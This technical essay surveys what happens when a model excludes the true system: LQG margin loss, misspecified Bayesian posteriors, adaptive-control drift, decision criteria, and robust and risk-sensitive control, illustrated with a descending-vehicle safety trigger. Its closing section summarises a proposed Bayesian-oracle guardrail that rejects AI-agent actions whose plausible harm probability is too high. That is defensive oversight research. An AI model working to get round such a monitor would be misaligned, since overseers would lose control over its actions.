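LQG and LQR both assign probability one to a single model of the plant, yet LQR tolerates large errors in the actuator. Ursu and Toader (2026), in *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator*, report that LQR's guarantee holds as long as the actuator has at least half its modelled strength. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, finds that LQG has no guaranteed margins when a filter has to estimate the state.

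His plant has two state variables, and the sensor measures only one of them:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The disturbance w has intensity σ, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The LQG controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f. The Kalman filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measurement and its prediction. The gains are

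$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

In this example only, d is a filter gain and not the vehicle's disturbance. Now suppose the real actuator delivers m times the command, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The loop can be stable only if

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)\,df > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 1+(1-m)\,df > 0.$$

The second condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df), so a large product df leaves almost no room for a stronger actuator. With q = σ = 1, both gains are 4.24 and the product is 17.9. The full stability test then allows only values of m between 0.92 and 1.06. If the actuator is 10% stronger than in the model, the deviation grows at about 9% per second.

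No choice of weights makes this design robust. Both gains are always at least 4, so the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 6.25% too strong, and the full test shows that it also becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 10% too weak. Larger weights make the loop less tolerant. With q = σ = 10,000, an actuator 0.01% too strong makes it unstable. Learning a model of a plant with such thin margins also takes far more data, as Lee and colleagues showed with examples.

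The filter causes the problem because it uses the modelled actuator to predict the effect of every command. If the real actuator is stronger, the controller acts on an estimate with a systematic error. If sensors measured both states, the controller with f = 4.24 would be stable for every m above 0.47.

According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem* (2025), this loss of LQR's margins led to considerable research in the 1980s on recovering them. The best-known result is loop transfer recovery, in which the engineer designs the filter for noise that is not really there. Suppose the engineer designs it for a disturbance that enters only through the actuator, in the equation for x₂. At an assumed intensity of 1, the permitted range of m is still only 0.91 to 1.08, but at an intensity of one million it widens to 0.52 to 6.05.

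One can read the fictitious noise as a crude prior over actuator errors. It represents the possibility that a command will not have its modelled effect, so the filter relies more on the sensor. But the filter gains rise from 4.24 to about 47 for one state and over 1,000 for the other, which makes the estimates much more sensitive to sensor noise. The average cost is also higher than LQG's if the original model was right.

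### Certainty about the closest wrong model

An engineer who puts a prior on a whole family of models can still choose the wrong family. What the posterior does then depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a model p_θ predicts data from the true distribution p₀:

$$D(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[\ln p_0(y) - \ln p_\theta(y)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true system's distribution of readings and a model's is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Each independent reading shifts the log posterior odds between two models, on average, by the difference between their divergences. Over thousands of readings, even a slight difference makes the odds overwhelmingly favor the model with the smaller divergence.

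In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that the posterior concentrates around the model with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. Their theorem requires independent observations from one distribution, enough prior probability near the closest model, and a family of models that is not too complex.

There may also be no single closest model. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that the posterior may then never converge. Suppose an engineer allows only d = 1 and d = −1 for the descending vehicle, with equal prior probability. The true disturbance is 0, so both models are equally wrong. After 100 readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, there is a 94% chance that the posterior gives one of them more than 95% probability. The noise in the readings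 determines which model is favoured, and further readings can reverse the result. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, without assuming that the model is correct.

### The vehicle with a wrong posterior

Suppose the engineer assumes that d is constant. On the real vehicle, d is 0 above a height of 1 m and 2.5 m/s² below that, perhaps because the engine draws in its own exhaust near the ground. The engineer takes 100 readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, all above 1 m, and they average 0.

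With the usual prior (mean 0, standard deviation 0.8), the posterior standard deviation is 0.05, so d is below 0.08 with 95% posterior probability. The trigger height for that bound is 0.41 m. The vehicle needs 0.80 m to stop, so it hits the ground at

$$v = \sqrt{4 - 2\,(5-2.5)\cdot 0.41} \approx 1.40\ \text{m/s}.$$

With 10,000 readings, the bound tightens to 0.008, the trigger falls to 0.40 m, and the impact speed rises slightly, to 1.41 m/s.

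The 100 readings made the wrapper more dangerous. With the prior alone, the 95% trigger would have been 0.54 m, and the vehicle would have crashed at 1.13 m/s. Minimising expected cost with a crash loss of L = 100 would have given a trigger of 0.81 m before the readings, which stops this vehicle with a centimetre to spare. After the readings, the same calculation gives a trigger of 0.42 m.

The constant model fits these readings perfectly because d was constant wherever the engineer measured it. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem identifies the model that best predicts data like those collected, but that model may predict poorly in the conditions where the wrapper has to work.

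Taking half the readings below 1 m helps less than expected. The readings then average 1.25, and the posterior concentrates on that value, although the disturbance is not 1.25 at any height. The trigger rises to 0.54 m, but the vehicle still lands at 1.13 m/s.

The wrapper also influences which data the engineer collects. Suppose the engineer starts with the safe trigger of 0.81 m and records d evenly over each descent from 2 m down to the trigger. This trigger keeps the vehicle away from the ground, which reduces the evidence that the trigger is needed. Only 16% of the readings come from below 1 m, so the average over all readings is 0.40. After enough readings, the engineer lowers the trigger to 0.43 m, and the next descent ends in an impact at 1.35 m/s.

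The theorem does not cover this situation, because the distribution of the data changes with the trigger. Economists study similar feedback in people who act on a wrong model. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out that general results usually assume the learner's actions converge, even though actions sometimes do not converge.

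### Error bars of the wrong width

A wrong model can also estimate d correctly but misstate the uncertainty. Suppose d really is constant, but the noise standard deviation is 1 instead of the assumed 0.5. After 100 readings, the posterior standard deviation is 0.05, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 across repeated sets of readings. The 95% credible interval therefore contains the true d only about 67% of the time. More readings narrow the interval and the spread of the estimates at the same rate, so coverage stays at about 67%.

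Jewson reviews the general result that a misspecified posterior has the width implied by the assumed noise, while the estimate's true spread also depends on the real noise. The width and the spread agree when the model is correct, which is why large-sample credible intervals are normally also confidence intervals.

Some misspecification does little harm to the estimate. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who assumes normal errors can still learn an unknown function correctly when the errors aren't normal. With enough data, a wrapper that used only the estimate of the function would be fine, but most of the wrappers described so far also use the estimate's error bars.

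### When the posterior misses the closest model

In practice, the posterior may not get near the closest model for a very long time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this with ordinary linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The outcome depended on four variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and the candidate models used between 0 and 50 variables. Each model assumed the noise had the same variance at every data point.

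The researchers violated only that assumption. They tossed a coin for each data point. On heads, they set every variable and the outcome to exactly zero. On tails, they drew the variables at random and added noise with twice the variance used in the comparison experiment, where the models were correct. The average noise variance across all points was therefore the same in both experiments, and the best model in the family still had the four correct coefficients.

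In the comparison experiment, standard Bayesian inference performed excellently. With the zeros mixed in, it favoured models with far too many variables, and its predictions were poor and overconfident. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed even larger samples when the researchers allowed up to 100 variables. This suggests that it might never recover if the number of variables were unlimited, though the researchers have not proved this for their regression model.

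The harmful points lay exactly on the correct line, so a search for outliers would not have found them. A machine's log could look similar if it mixes long idle periods, when prediction is nearly perfect, with periods of activity. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether similar problems occur in real data.

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

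$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \ \propto\ p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}.$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. The SafeBayes algorithm tries values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each η, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the points so far, and averages the log-loss on the next point over models drawn at random from this posterior. It then chooses the η with the smallest total loss.

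The algorithm has to score models drawn at random from the posterior rather than their mixture. A mixture of many bad models can predict the distribution of the next point better than the best single model, so scoring the mixture, or choosing the learning rate η by Bayes' rule, would favour an η near 1. A single draw from a widely spread posterior usually predicts badly, so scoring single draws favours a smaller η.

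In the experiments, SafeBayes was far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. The supporting theorem is narrower, because it requires a limit on how much the probabilities that two models give to an observation can differ, and it applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes so far.

### An adaptive controller with missing dynamics

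Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains during operation. Many use no probabilities, but their designers also choose a family of plants and let the data determine the parameters, so the same problem arises if the family excludes the true plant. In the late 1970s, control theorists proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable for every plant in the assumed family. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) then showed how easily these algorithms fail on a plant just outside that family.

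In their main simulations, the algorithm assumed a plant with one state variable, which on its own responds over about a second. The simulated plant also had two extra, well-damped state variables, which responded about 15 times faster:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The algorithm changes its feedback gain at a rate proportional to the product of the measured output and the tracking error (the difference between the output and its target). A sinusoidal disturbance appears in both factors, and the product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average. The gain therefore drifts steadily even when the output seems to have settled.

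The one-variable model is stable under any amount of negative feedback, so the designer has no reason to worry about a drifting gain. But the loop with the simulated plant becomes unstable once the gain drifts from its initial value of −0.65 past about −17.

Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant target of 2 and a disturbance of amplitude 0.5 at 8 radians per second. The output appeared to settle into a small oscillation while the gain drifted, until the loop became unstable. The same happened with disturbances at every frequency they tried. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, because the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's amplitude. At 16.1 radians per second, where the missing dynamics reverse the plant's response, instability came much sooner. A sine wave in the target at that frequency caused instability even without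 a disturbance.

They recommended using such algorithms only where stability could be guaranteed by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup controller. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström explained that a constant target gives the algorithm too little information to determine its parameters. He suggested monitoring the information content of the signals and switching off adaptation when that content is low.

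Later researchers restricted the drift itself. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues study an algorithm that keeps the adaptive parameters within a boundary. They prove that it is robust to dynamics missing from the model when the plant is linear and all its states are measured. The engineer has to choose the boundary in advance, which adds a worst-case element to the design.

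### Tails that are too thin

A prior can also give the true plant a positive probability that is far too small. The table shows how replacing the normal prior with a Student-t distribution of the same centre and scale (0.8) changes the expected-cost trigger for L = 100. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and fewer degrees of freedom make them heavier.

| Prior for d | Best trigger height | Largest d at which the vehicle stops | Crash probability under that prior | Vehicles needed to tell it from the normal |
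|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.81 m | 2.5 | 0.08% | |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.96 m | 2.9 | 0.2% | about 270 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.31 m | 3.5 | 1.1% | about 45 |

The last column gives the number of vehicles after which the data favour the normal prior by 20 to 1 on average. It assumes that d really is normally distributed across the fleet and that the engineer can measure each vehicle's d exactly.

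If the fleet follows the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a trigger of 0.81 m causes crashes on 2.5% of vehicles, about 30 times the rate the engineer expects. For 0.4% of vehicles, d is above 5, so no trigger height would help. Part of the change from 0.81 m to 1.31 m comes from this Student-t's larger standard deviation, which is 1.39 rather than 0.8. Rescaling the distribution to a standard deviation of 0.8 gives a trigger of 0.93 m.

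The 45 vehicles would have to be a fair sample of the fleet. If the engineer tests only vehicles whose d is within 0.8 of the mean, perhaps because the factory rejects the others as prototypes, the two priors predict almost identical data. Their densities differ by at most about 4% over that range, and reaching the same odds would take roughly 9,000 vehicles.

Thin tails in the noise model cause a different problem. As Jewson explains, the log-loss on an observation grows without limit as the model's probability for it goes to zero, so one extreme reading can dominate the estimate. Suppose d is 0 everywhere and 99 of the engineer's readings average 0, but a sensor fault produces one reading of −50 m/s². If the model assumes normal noise with standard deviation 0.5, the posterior mean moves to −0.50 while the posterior standard deviation stays at 0.05. The trigger falls to 0.37 m, less than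 the 0.40 m needed, so the vehicle lands at 0.55 m/s on every descent.

The traditional Bayesian remedy is a noise model with heavy tails, which makes one extreme reading much less influential. Another remedy is to replace the log-loss with a bounded one, such as the loss based on the β-divergence. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) compares the two approaches on data contaminated with outliers. With Bayes' rule, normal and Student-t models gave very different predictions. With the β-divergence, the difference between their predictions, measured by energy distance, was about 60 times smaller.

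This robustness can be harmful in a safety wrapper. If only 5 of the 100 readings came from below 1 m and showed a disturbance of 2.5, a robust method would treat them much like sensor faults and estimate d at close to 0. Only the engineer can decide whether rare readings like these are errors or evidence of a real hazard.

### Richer priors, predictive checks and tempered posteriors

A Bayesian can reply that all these engineers chose their priors badly. For the vehicle with a height-dependent disturbance, a better model would have separate unknowns for d above and below 1 m. Readings taken above 1 m then leave the uncertainty about d below 1 m unchanged, so the engineer keeps the trigger that the prior gave, which is 0.54 m for 95% confidence or 0.81 m for L = 100. Only the 0.81 m trigger stops the vehicle.

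The engineer still has to suspect that height matters before any reading shows it. A Gaussian process over height would not need a boundary at 1 m, but its kernel would determine how fast the error bars widen below the lowest reading. The kernel can be wrong too. A larger family of models is no safer if every model in it is wrong in the same way, as when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed more variables. Jewson adds that flexible models can be harder to interpret and compute, and that even some very complex ones may be misspecified.

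Predictive checks compare the data with what the posterior predicts. If half the vehicle's readings come from below 1 m, a check immediately shows that the constant model is wrong, because the readings scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1.35 instead of the 0.5 the model predicts. If all the readings come from above 1 m, the model passes every check. The first reading below 1 m would be five standard deviations from the model's prediction, but the vehicle would pass 0.80 m, the lowest height from which it can stop, a tenth of a second after passing 1 m.

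Checks are also poor at detecting errors in the prior's tails. Suppose d follows the Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom across the fleet, so that a trigger of 0.81 m causes crashes on 0.5% of vehicles instead of the expected 0.08%. If 100 vehicles are measured, there is a 61% chance that none has a d large enough to cause a crash.

According to Grünwald and van Ommen, SafeBayes itself works partly as a check, because it chooses a learning rate well below 1 only when the standard posterior is spread over models that make different predictions. In the vehicle example, the posterior is tightly concentrated on a wrong value, so SafeBayes would not choose such a low rate and the check would miss the error.

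Tempering works well when only the width of the posterior is wrong. In the example with twice the assumed noise, a learning rate of 0.25 doubles the posterior standard deviation to the correct value of 0.1, so the credible interval again contains the true d about 95% of the time. With several parameters, a single learning rate generally can't correct the width for all of them, so some methods reshape the posterior instead.

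Tempering does not move the posterior to a disturbance that is absent from the data. With the 100 readings from above 1 m, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the trigger only from 0.41 m to 0.42 m, and the vehicle lands at 1.38 m/s. A learning rate of 0 restores the prior, whose 95% trigger is 0.54 m, and the vehicle still lands at 1.13 m/s.

Engineers can also test how much the trigger height depends on the model by repeating the calculation with different models, as in the table of tail shapes. Jewson notes that formal analyses of this kind are rare for the likelihood, and that models with different parameters are hard to compare. Comparison is easier for a wrapper because every model leads to a trigger height. The three heights in the table range from 0.81 m to 1.31 m, so the tail shape matters. But the engineer cannot use Bayes' rule to choose among them without first assigning probabilities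 to the tail shapes, and those probabilities would be another prior.

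## Choosing between the two criteria, and designs that combine them

Worst-case design fails when its model set leaves out the real plant, and expected-performance design fails when its prior does the same. An engineer worried about both failures still has to choose a criterion. Decision theorists have argued over this choice for decades, and their arguments rest on assumptions an engineer can check for a particular wrapper.

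### Savage's case for averaging

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 is the main argument for minimising average loss. It shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. If utility is the negative of loss, this means minimising average loss, as expected-performance design does. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities from preferences but taken probabilities as given, while Savage derived both from preferences.

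The sure-thing principle, or P2, is the axiom that rules out worst-case design. If two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it doesn't. Suppose wrapper A has a loss of 2 in strong wind, wrapper B has a loss of 3, and both have the same loss after a sensor fault. If the loss after a fault is 1, A is the minimax choice. If it is 5, both wrappers have a worst-case loss of 5 and tie under minimax, although A is still better in wind and no worse after a fault.

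Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object that Savage's axioms require only consistency, so a person who gives zero probability to smoking being harmful violates none of them. In their main example, a health official must decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. They argue that picking a probability arbitrarily and acting on it would be irrational, because a rational belief also needs support from evidence. In such cases they see two imperfect options: keeping to an established default or preparing for the worst case.

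### Minimax, regret and sets of priors

Abraham Wald proposed the minimax criterion for statistics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes his view that the criterion is reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Economists call the rule maximin because they maximise the smallest utility instead of minimising the largest loss.

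Savage suggested a milder version, minimax regret, which compares each design with the best one for the same plant:

$$\min_K\ \sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big[J(K,\theta)-\min_{K'}J(K',\theta)\Big].$$

For the descending vehicle with |d| ≤ 2, minimax and minimax regret both give a trigger of 0.67 m if the crash loss L is above 0.67. The largest regret at that height is 0.38, which occurs when the vehicle needed only 0.29 m. Any lower trigger has a regret of up to L.

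Minimax regret has the drawback that adding a design can change the engineer's choice between the existing ones, even if the engineer rejects the new design. Suppose design A has a loss of 2 on a light vehicle and 6 on a heavy one, while design B has losses of 5 and 4. Their largest regrets are 2 and 3, so the engineer chooses A. Now add design C, with losses of 9 and 0. The largest regrets become 6 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, so the engineer switches to B.

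Gilboa and Schmeidler start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, since red and black in the unknown urn cannot both have a probability below one half. A person who considers a set C of priors and judges each bet by its worst expected value would choose this way. For a wrapper, the rule is

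$$\min_K\ \max_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[J(K,\theta)\big].$$

They prove that a person's preferences follow this rule exactly when they satisfy certain axioms, two of which replace Savage's stronger independence axiom. The first is that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome must not reverse the preference between them. The second is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either, because mixing can hedge. The preferences determine C, but the axioms don't specify which set an engineer should use.

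The rule gives expected-performance design when C contains a single prior, and worst-case design when C contains every distribution on the model set. For an intermediate case, suppose the engineer trusts the standard deviation of 0.8 for d but knows only that the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. With L = 100, the trigger rises from 0.81 m to 0.97 m.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that the evidence alone justifies from those that also require caution. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. By this test, a trigger of 0.81 m is better than one of 0.40 m. Neither 0.81 m nor 0.97 m passes the test against the other, because 0.81 m is better if the mean is 0 and 0.97 m is better if it is 0.5. The engineer then has to choose the trigger whose smallest expected utility across the set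 is higher, which the paper calls subjectively rational.

### Three questions about the wrapper

Whether these arguments favour averaging depends first on the engineer's evidence for a prior. A manufacturer that has measured d on several hundred vehicles has good evidence for the centre of the distribution and weaker evidence for its tail. If nobody has measured the disturbance near the ground, a prior for it is a guess. The engineer can then average over the measured disturbance and take the worst case over the unmeasured one. If d is normal with standard deviation 0.8 m/s² high up, and the ground adds an unmeasured disturbance of between 0 and 1 m/s², this method gives a trigger of 1.20 m for L = 100.

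Savage's full set of axioms also implies that utility is bounded, so his theorem does not support averaging a loss that is infinite for unstable plants. An engineer can fix this by capping the loss, since a machine can be destroyed only once. Minimax needs a limit on the model set. If the set contains a vehicle that cannot stop, every trigger has a worst loss of at least L, so minimax gives no reason to protect the other vehicles.

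Many engineers justify using the average by appealing to repetition, though Savage's argument doesn't depend on it. A manufacturer with a thousand vehicles, each with its own independent d, can expect a total loss fairly close to a thousand times the average, but the owner of one vehicle can't count on a loss close to the average. Even for the manufacturer, repetition does not remove an error in the prior, because the same error affects the whole fleet.

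### Reading a worst-case design as a belief

The two criteria are more closely related than the dispute suggests. An average never exceeds a maximum, so for any prior π

$$\min_K\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[J(K,\theta)\big]\ \le\ \min_K\ \sup_{\theta}\ J(K,\theta).$$

Statisticians call a prior π* least favourable if it makes the two sides equal. The minimax design then also minimises average loss under π*, because its average loss is at most the right-hand side and no design can have an average loss below the left-hand side. Such a prior exists, for example, if the model set is finite and the engineer may choose at random among finitely many designs. Grünwald and Dawid describe this as the saddle point of a game in which Nature chooses the distribution and the decision maker chooses the response, in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

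For the descending vehicle with |d| ≤ 2, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on d = 2. The engineer who triggers at 0.67 m therefore acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the disturbance is as large as possible. This belief may be a harmless exaggeration before any tests, but it would be absurd after 100 readings with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and an average of 1 m/s², because that average is ten standard errors below the predicted 2 m/s².

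The belief can also change with the task. Suppose a second wrapper keeps the same vehicle from climbing into a ceiling. Its worst case is the strongest upward push, so its least favourable prior puts all its probability on d = −2. No consistent set of beliefs could support both designs, since the evidence about d is the same whether the engineer is worried about the floor or the ceiling.

An engineer who uses minimax doesn't have to believe the least favourable prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that even probabilities derived from preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms need not be a person's actual beliefs. But the prior is still a useful check on the model set. If the data clearly contradict it, the set probably includes plants that the engineer could rule out.

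Least favourable priors are not always extreme. Grünwald and Dawid show that, for predicting a quantity under log-loss, the least favourable distribution is the one with maximum entropy. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance of d, that distribution is normal. But for stopping the vehicle, the least favourable distribution with the same mean and variance is quite different, as the calculations for sets of distributions below show.

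### Exponential cost

One way to combine the criteria is to keep a single probability model but penalise high costs more than proportionally. If C is the total cost of a run, risk-sensitive control minimises

$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sC}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}[C]+\frac{s}{2}\operatorname{Var}(C),$$

where s > 0 sets the aversion to risk and the approximation holds for small s. David Jacobson showed in 1973 that, for a linear plant with normal noise and quadratic cost, the best controller also solves a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbance. Peter Whittle extended the theory to noisy measurements, and Keith Glover and John Doyle established the general link with H-infinity control in 1988.

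For the one-variable plant dx/dt = x + u + w, with white noise of unit intensity, the risk-sensitive gain k solves

$$1+2k-(1-2s)\,k^2=0.$$

This is the H-infinity equation with 2s in place of γ⁻². At s = 0 the gain is LQR's 2.41, and at s = 1/8 it is 3.10, the H-infinity gain for γ = 2. At s = 1/2 and above, no gain keeps the criterion finite.

The link exists because an exponential average is itself a worst case. With P for the assumed distribution of the noise and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

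$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{sC}\big]=\sup_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\frac{1}{s}D(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

The opponent may choose any distribution Q but is penalized for Q's distance from P, so the average cost under any Q is at most the risk-sensitive cost plus D(Q‖P)/s. In the example with k = 3.10, if an unmodelled push is added to the noise, the long-run average cost is at most 3.10 plus four times the push's mean square.

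The bound in this guarantee rises gradually as the real disturbance departs from the model, but it can still become useless. If commands arrive 0.47 seconds late, the delay acts as a disturbance that grows with the deviation. The loop is then unstable, so the disturbance and the bound both grow without limit.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the same penalty to describe people who treat their model as an approximation and suspect that an unknown model near it generates the data. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing the strength of the penalty based on how easily the available data could distinguish the worst-case model from the approximate one.

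### A ball of distributions

Distributionally robust control sets a limit on the distance instead of charging for it:

$$\min_K\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[J(K,\theta)\big].$$

The guarantee bounds the average loss under every distribution in a ball of radius ρ around the prior P. Choosing the design with the smallest bound is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with the ball as the set of priors. The largest average loss over the ball equals the smallest value of λρ + λ ln E_P[e^{J/λ}] over λ > 0, so the engineer can compute it from an exponential average like the one in risk-sensitive control.

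Suppose the ball of distributions has radius 0.1 around the vehicle's normal prior. If the real fleet followed a distribution at that distance from the prior, measurements of about 30 vehicles would on average favour that distribution over the prior by 20 to 1. With a trigger of 0.81 m, the crash probability is 0.08% under the prior but can reach 3.5% under other distributions in the ball. The table gives the best triggers for L = 100.

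| Distributions allowed for d | Best trigger | Largest d at which the vehicle stops | Highest crash probability in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.81 m | 2.5 | 0.08% |
| Normal, mean between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.97 m | 2.9 | 0.1% |
| Any within divergence 0.1 of the normal | 1.4 m | 3.6 | 1.4% |
| Any with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8 | 1.94 m | 4.0 | 3.9% |

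In the last row, the least favourable distribution gives 3.9% of vehicles a disturbance of just over 3.97, barely enough to defeat the trigger, and the rest a disturbance of −0.16. A real factory seems unlikely to produce such a fleet, yet protecting against it requires more than a metre of extra height compared with the normal prior.

The ball of radius 0.1 contains the Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, whose divergence from the normal is 0.02, but not the one with 3 degrees of freedom, whose divergence is 0.65. More importantly, every distribution with a finite divergence from the prior gives zero probability wherever the prior does. If the prior allows only constant disturbances, no radius will include a disturbance that appears near the ground.

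Other measures of distance avoid part of this problem. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give probability to values of d that the prior excludes. But no value of d can represent a disturbance that varies with height, so the engineer still has to add it to the model.

### The worst case over a credible region

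An engineer can also use the posterior only to choose the model set. Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019), in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, do this for linear plants with a known noise level and a flat prior. With μ and Σ for the posterior mean and covariance, the controller minimises the worst cost over a credible ellipsoid:

$$\min_K\ \sup_{\theta}\ J(K,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\theta-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\theta-\mu)\le c.$$

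The constant c sets the probability 1 − δ that the true plant is in the ellipsoid. If the true plant is in the ellipsoid, its cost is at most the computed bound. To make the problem convex, Umenberger and colleagues enlarge the ellipsoid and minimise an upper bound on the worst-case cost. These changes make the design more cautious but keep the guarantee.

Their method also includes experiment planning, which adds random commands to reduce uncertainty in the parameters that most affect the worst-case cost. This is possible because the designer can use the posterior to predict how much the region will shrink. In simulations and on a servo-mechanism with hardware in the loop, the method performed better and more robustly than the alternatives they tried.

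The design does not bound the cost when the plant lies outside the ellipsoid, and the probability of this is δ only if the true plant is linear. For example, for the vehicle with a disturbance near the ground, 100 readings taken above 1 m shrink the 95% region to d between −0.1 and 0.1. The worst-case trigger over that region is 0.41 m, and the vehicle hits the ground at 1.40 m/s, the same speed as under the purely Bayesian design.

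### Sampled scenarios and regret against hindsight

Scenario optimisation replaces the model set with N plants drawn at random, and the design has to work on all of them. The engineer doesn't need a formula for the distribution, only independent samples from it, such as measurements on N vehicles. If the design problem is convex with n decision variables, and the engineer accepts failure on a fraction ε of plants, it is enough to take

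$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(n+\ln\frac{1}{\beta}\Big).$$

With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, the design then works on all but a fraction ε of plants from the same distribution. The vehicle has one design variable, the trigger height, which is set to the largest stopping distance in the sample. With ε = 5% and β = 1%, the formula gives a sample size of 225 vehicles, though an exact calculation shows that 90 are enough. With 90 vehicles drawn from the normal prior, the trigger is typically about 0.65 m. An engineer who knew the distribution exactly would need 0.54 m, so the additional 11 cm comes from knowing it only through samples.

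Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems*, combine sampling with a strict form of regret. They compare the controller with a clairvoyant one that knows the plant θ and the whole disturbance sequence w in advance. Their controller π minimises

$$\max_{k=1,\dots,N}\ \max_{\|w\|\le 1}\ \big[J(\pi,w,\theta^k)-J(\psi,w,\theta^k)\big],$$

where the θᵏ are the sampled plants and ψ is the clairvoyant controller. Sampling is what makes the comparison possible, because nobody can compute the clairvoyant commands for an unknown plant, but anyone can for a sampled one. For all but a fraction ε of plants, the cost is at most the clairvoyant cost plus a constant R. The method can also include safety limits, which then hold with the same probability.

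An H-infinity design on the same samples gives a single cost bound, H, however mild the disturbance. The regret bound is lower whenever a clairvoyant controller's cost would be below H − R. Martin and colleagues compared the two designs on a simulated mass-spring-damper system, using 5,000 samples in which the stiffness and damping each varied by up to 20%. The regret design had lower costs under several common types of disturbance. It often did better even under the worst disturbance for a given plant, because the H-infinity design is optimal only for the worst combination of plant and disturbance.

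The controller has to measure the disturbance after it acts. The number of samples required also grows with the number of design variables. By the paper's formula, a 20-step controller for this small plant has 381 variables, which requires about 15,300 samples at ε = 5% and β = 10%. Restricting the controller to respond in the same way at every step cuts the variables to 39 and the samples to about 1,650. This restriction increased the regret bound by at most 9%.

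This guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. If the factory changes its engine supplier, the theorem no longer covers the vehicles it builds, even if all their parameters stay within the old range.

### A Bayesian oracle that looks for danger

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar combination as a guardrail for AI agents in general. The guardrail uses the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible to estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Averaging over the posterior could miss a danger that only a minority of hypotheses predict, while taking the worst of all hypotheses would reject almost every action.

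To decide what is plausible, the method ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The theorem for data that need not be independent states that, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ

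$$\text{true probability of harm}\ \le\ \max_{i\,\in\,\text{plausible set}}\ P(\text{harm}\mid\text{hypothesis } i)$$

for every action at every time. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability does not increase on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth therefore never falls below δ times its prior, and this keeps it in the plausible set.

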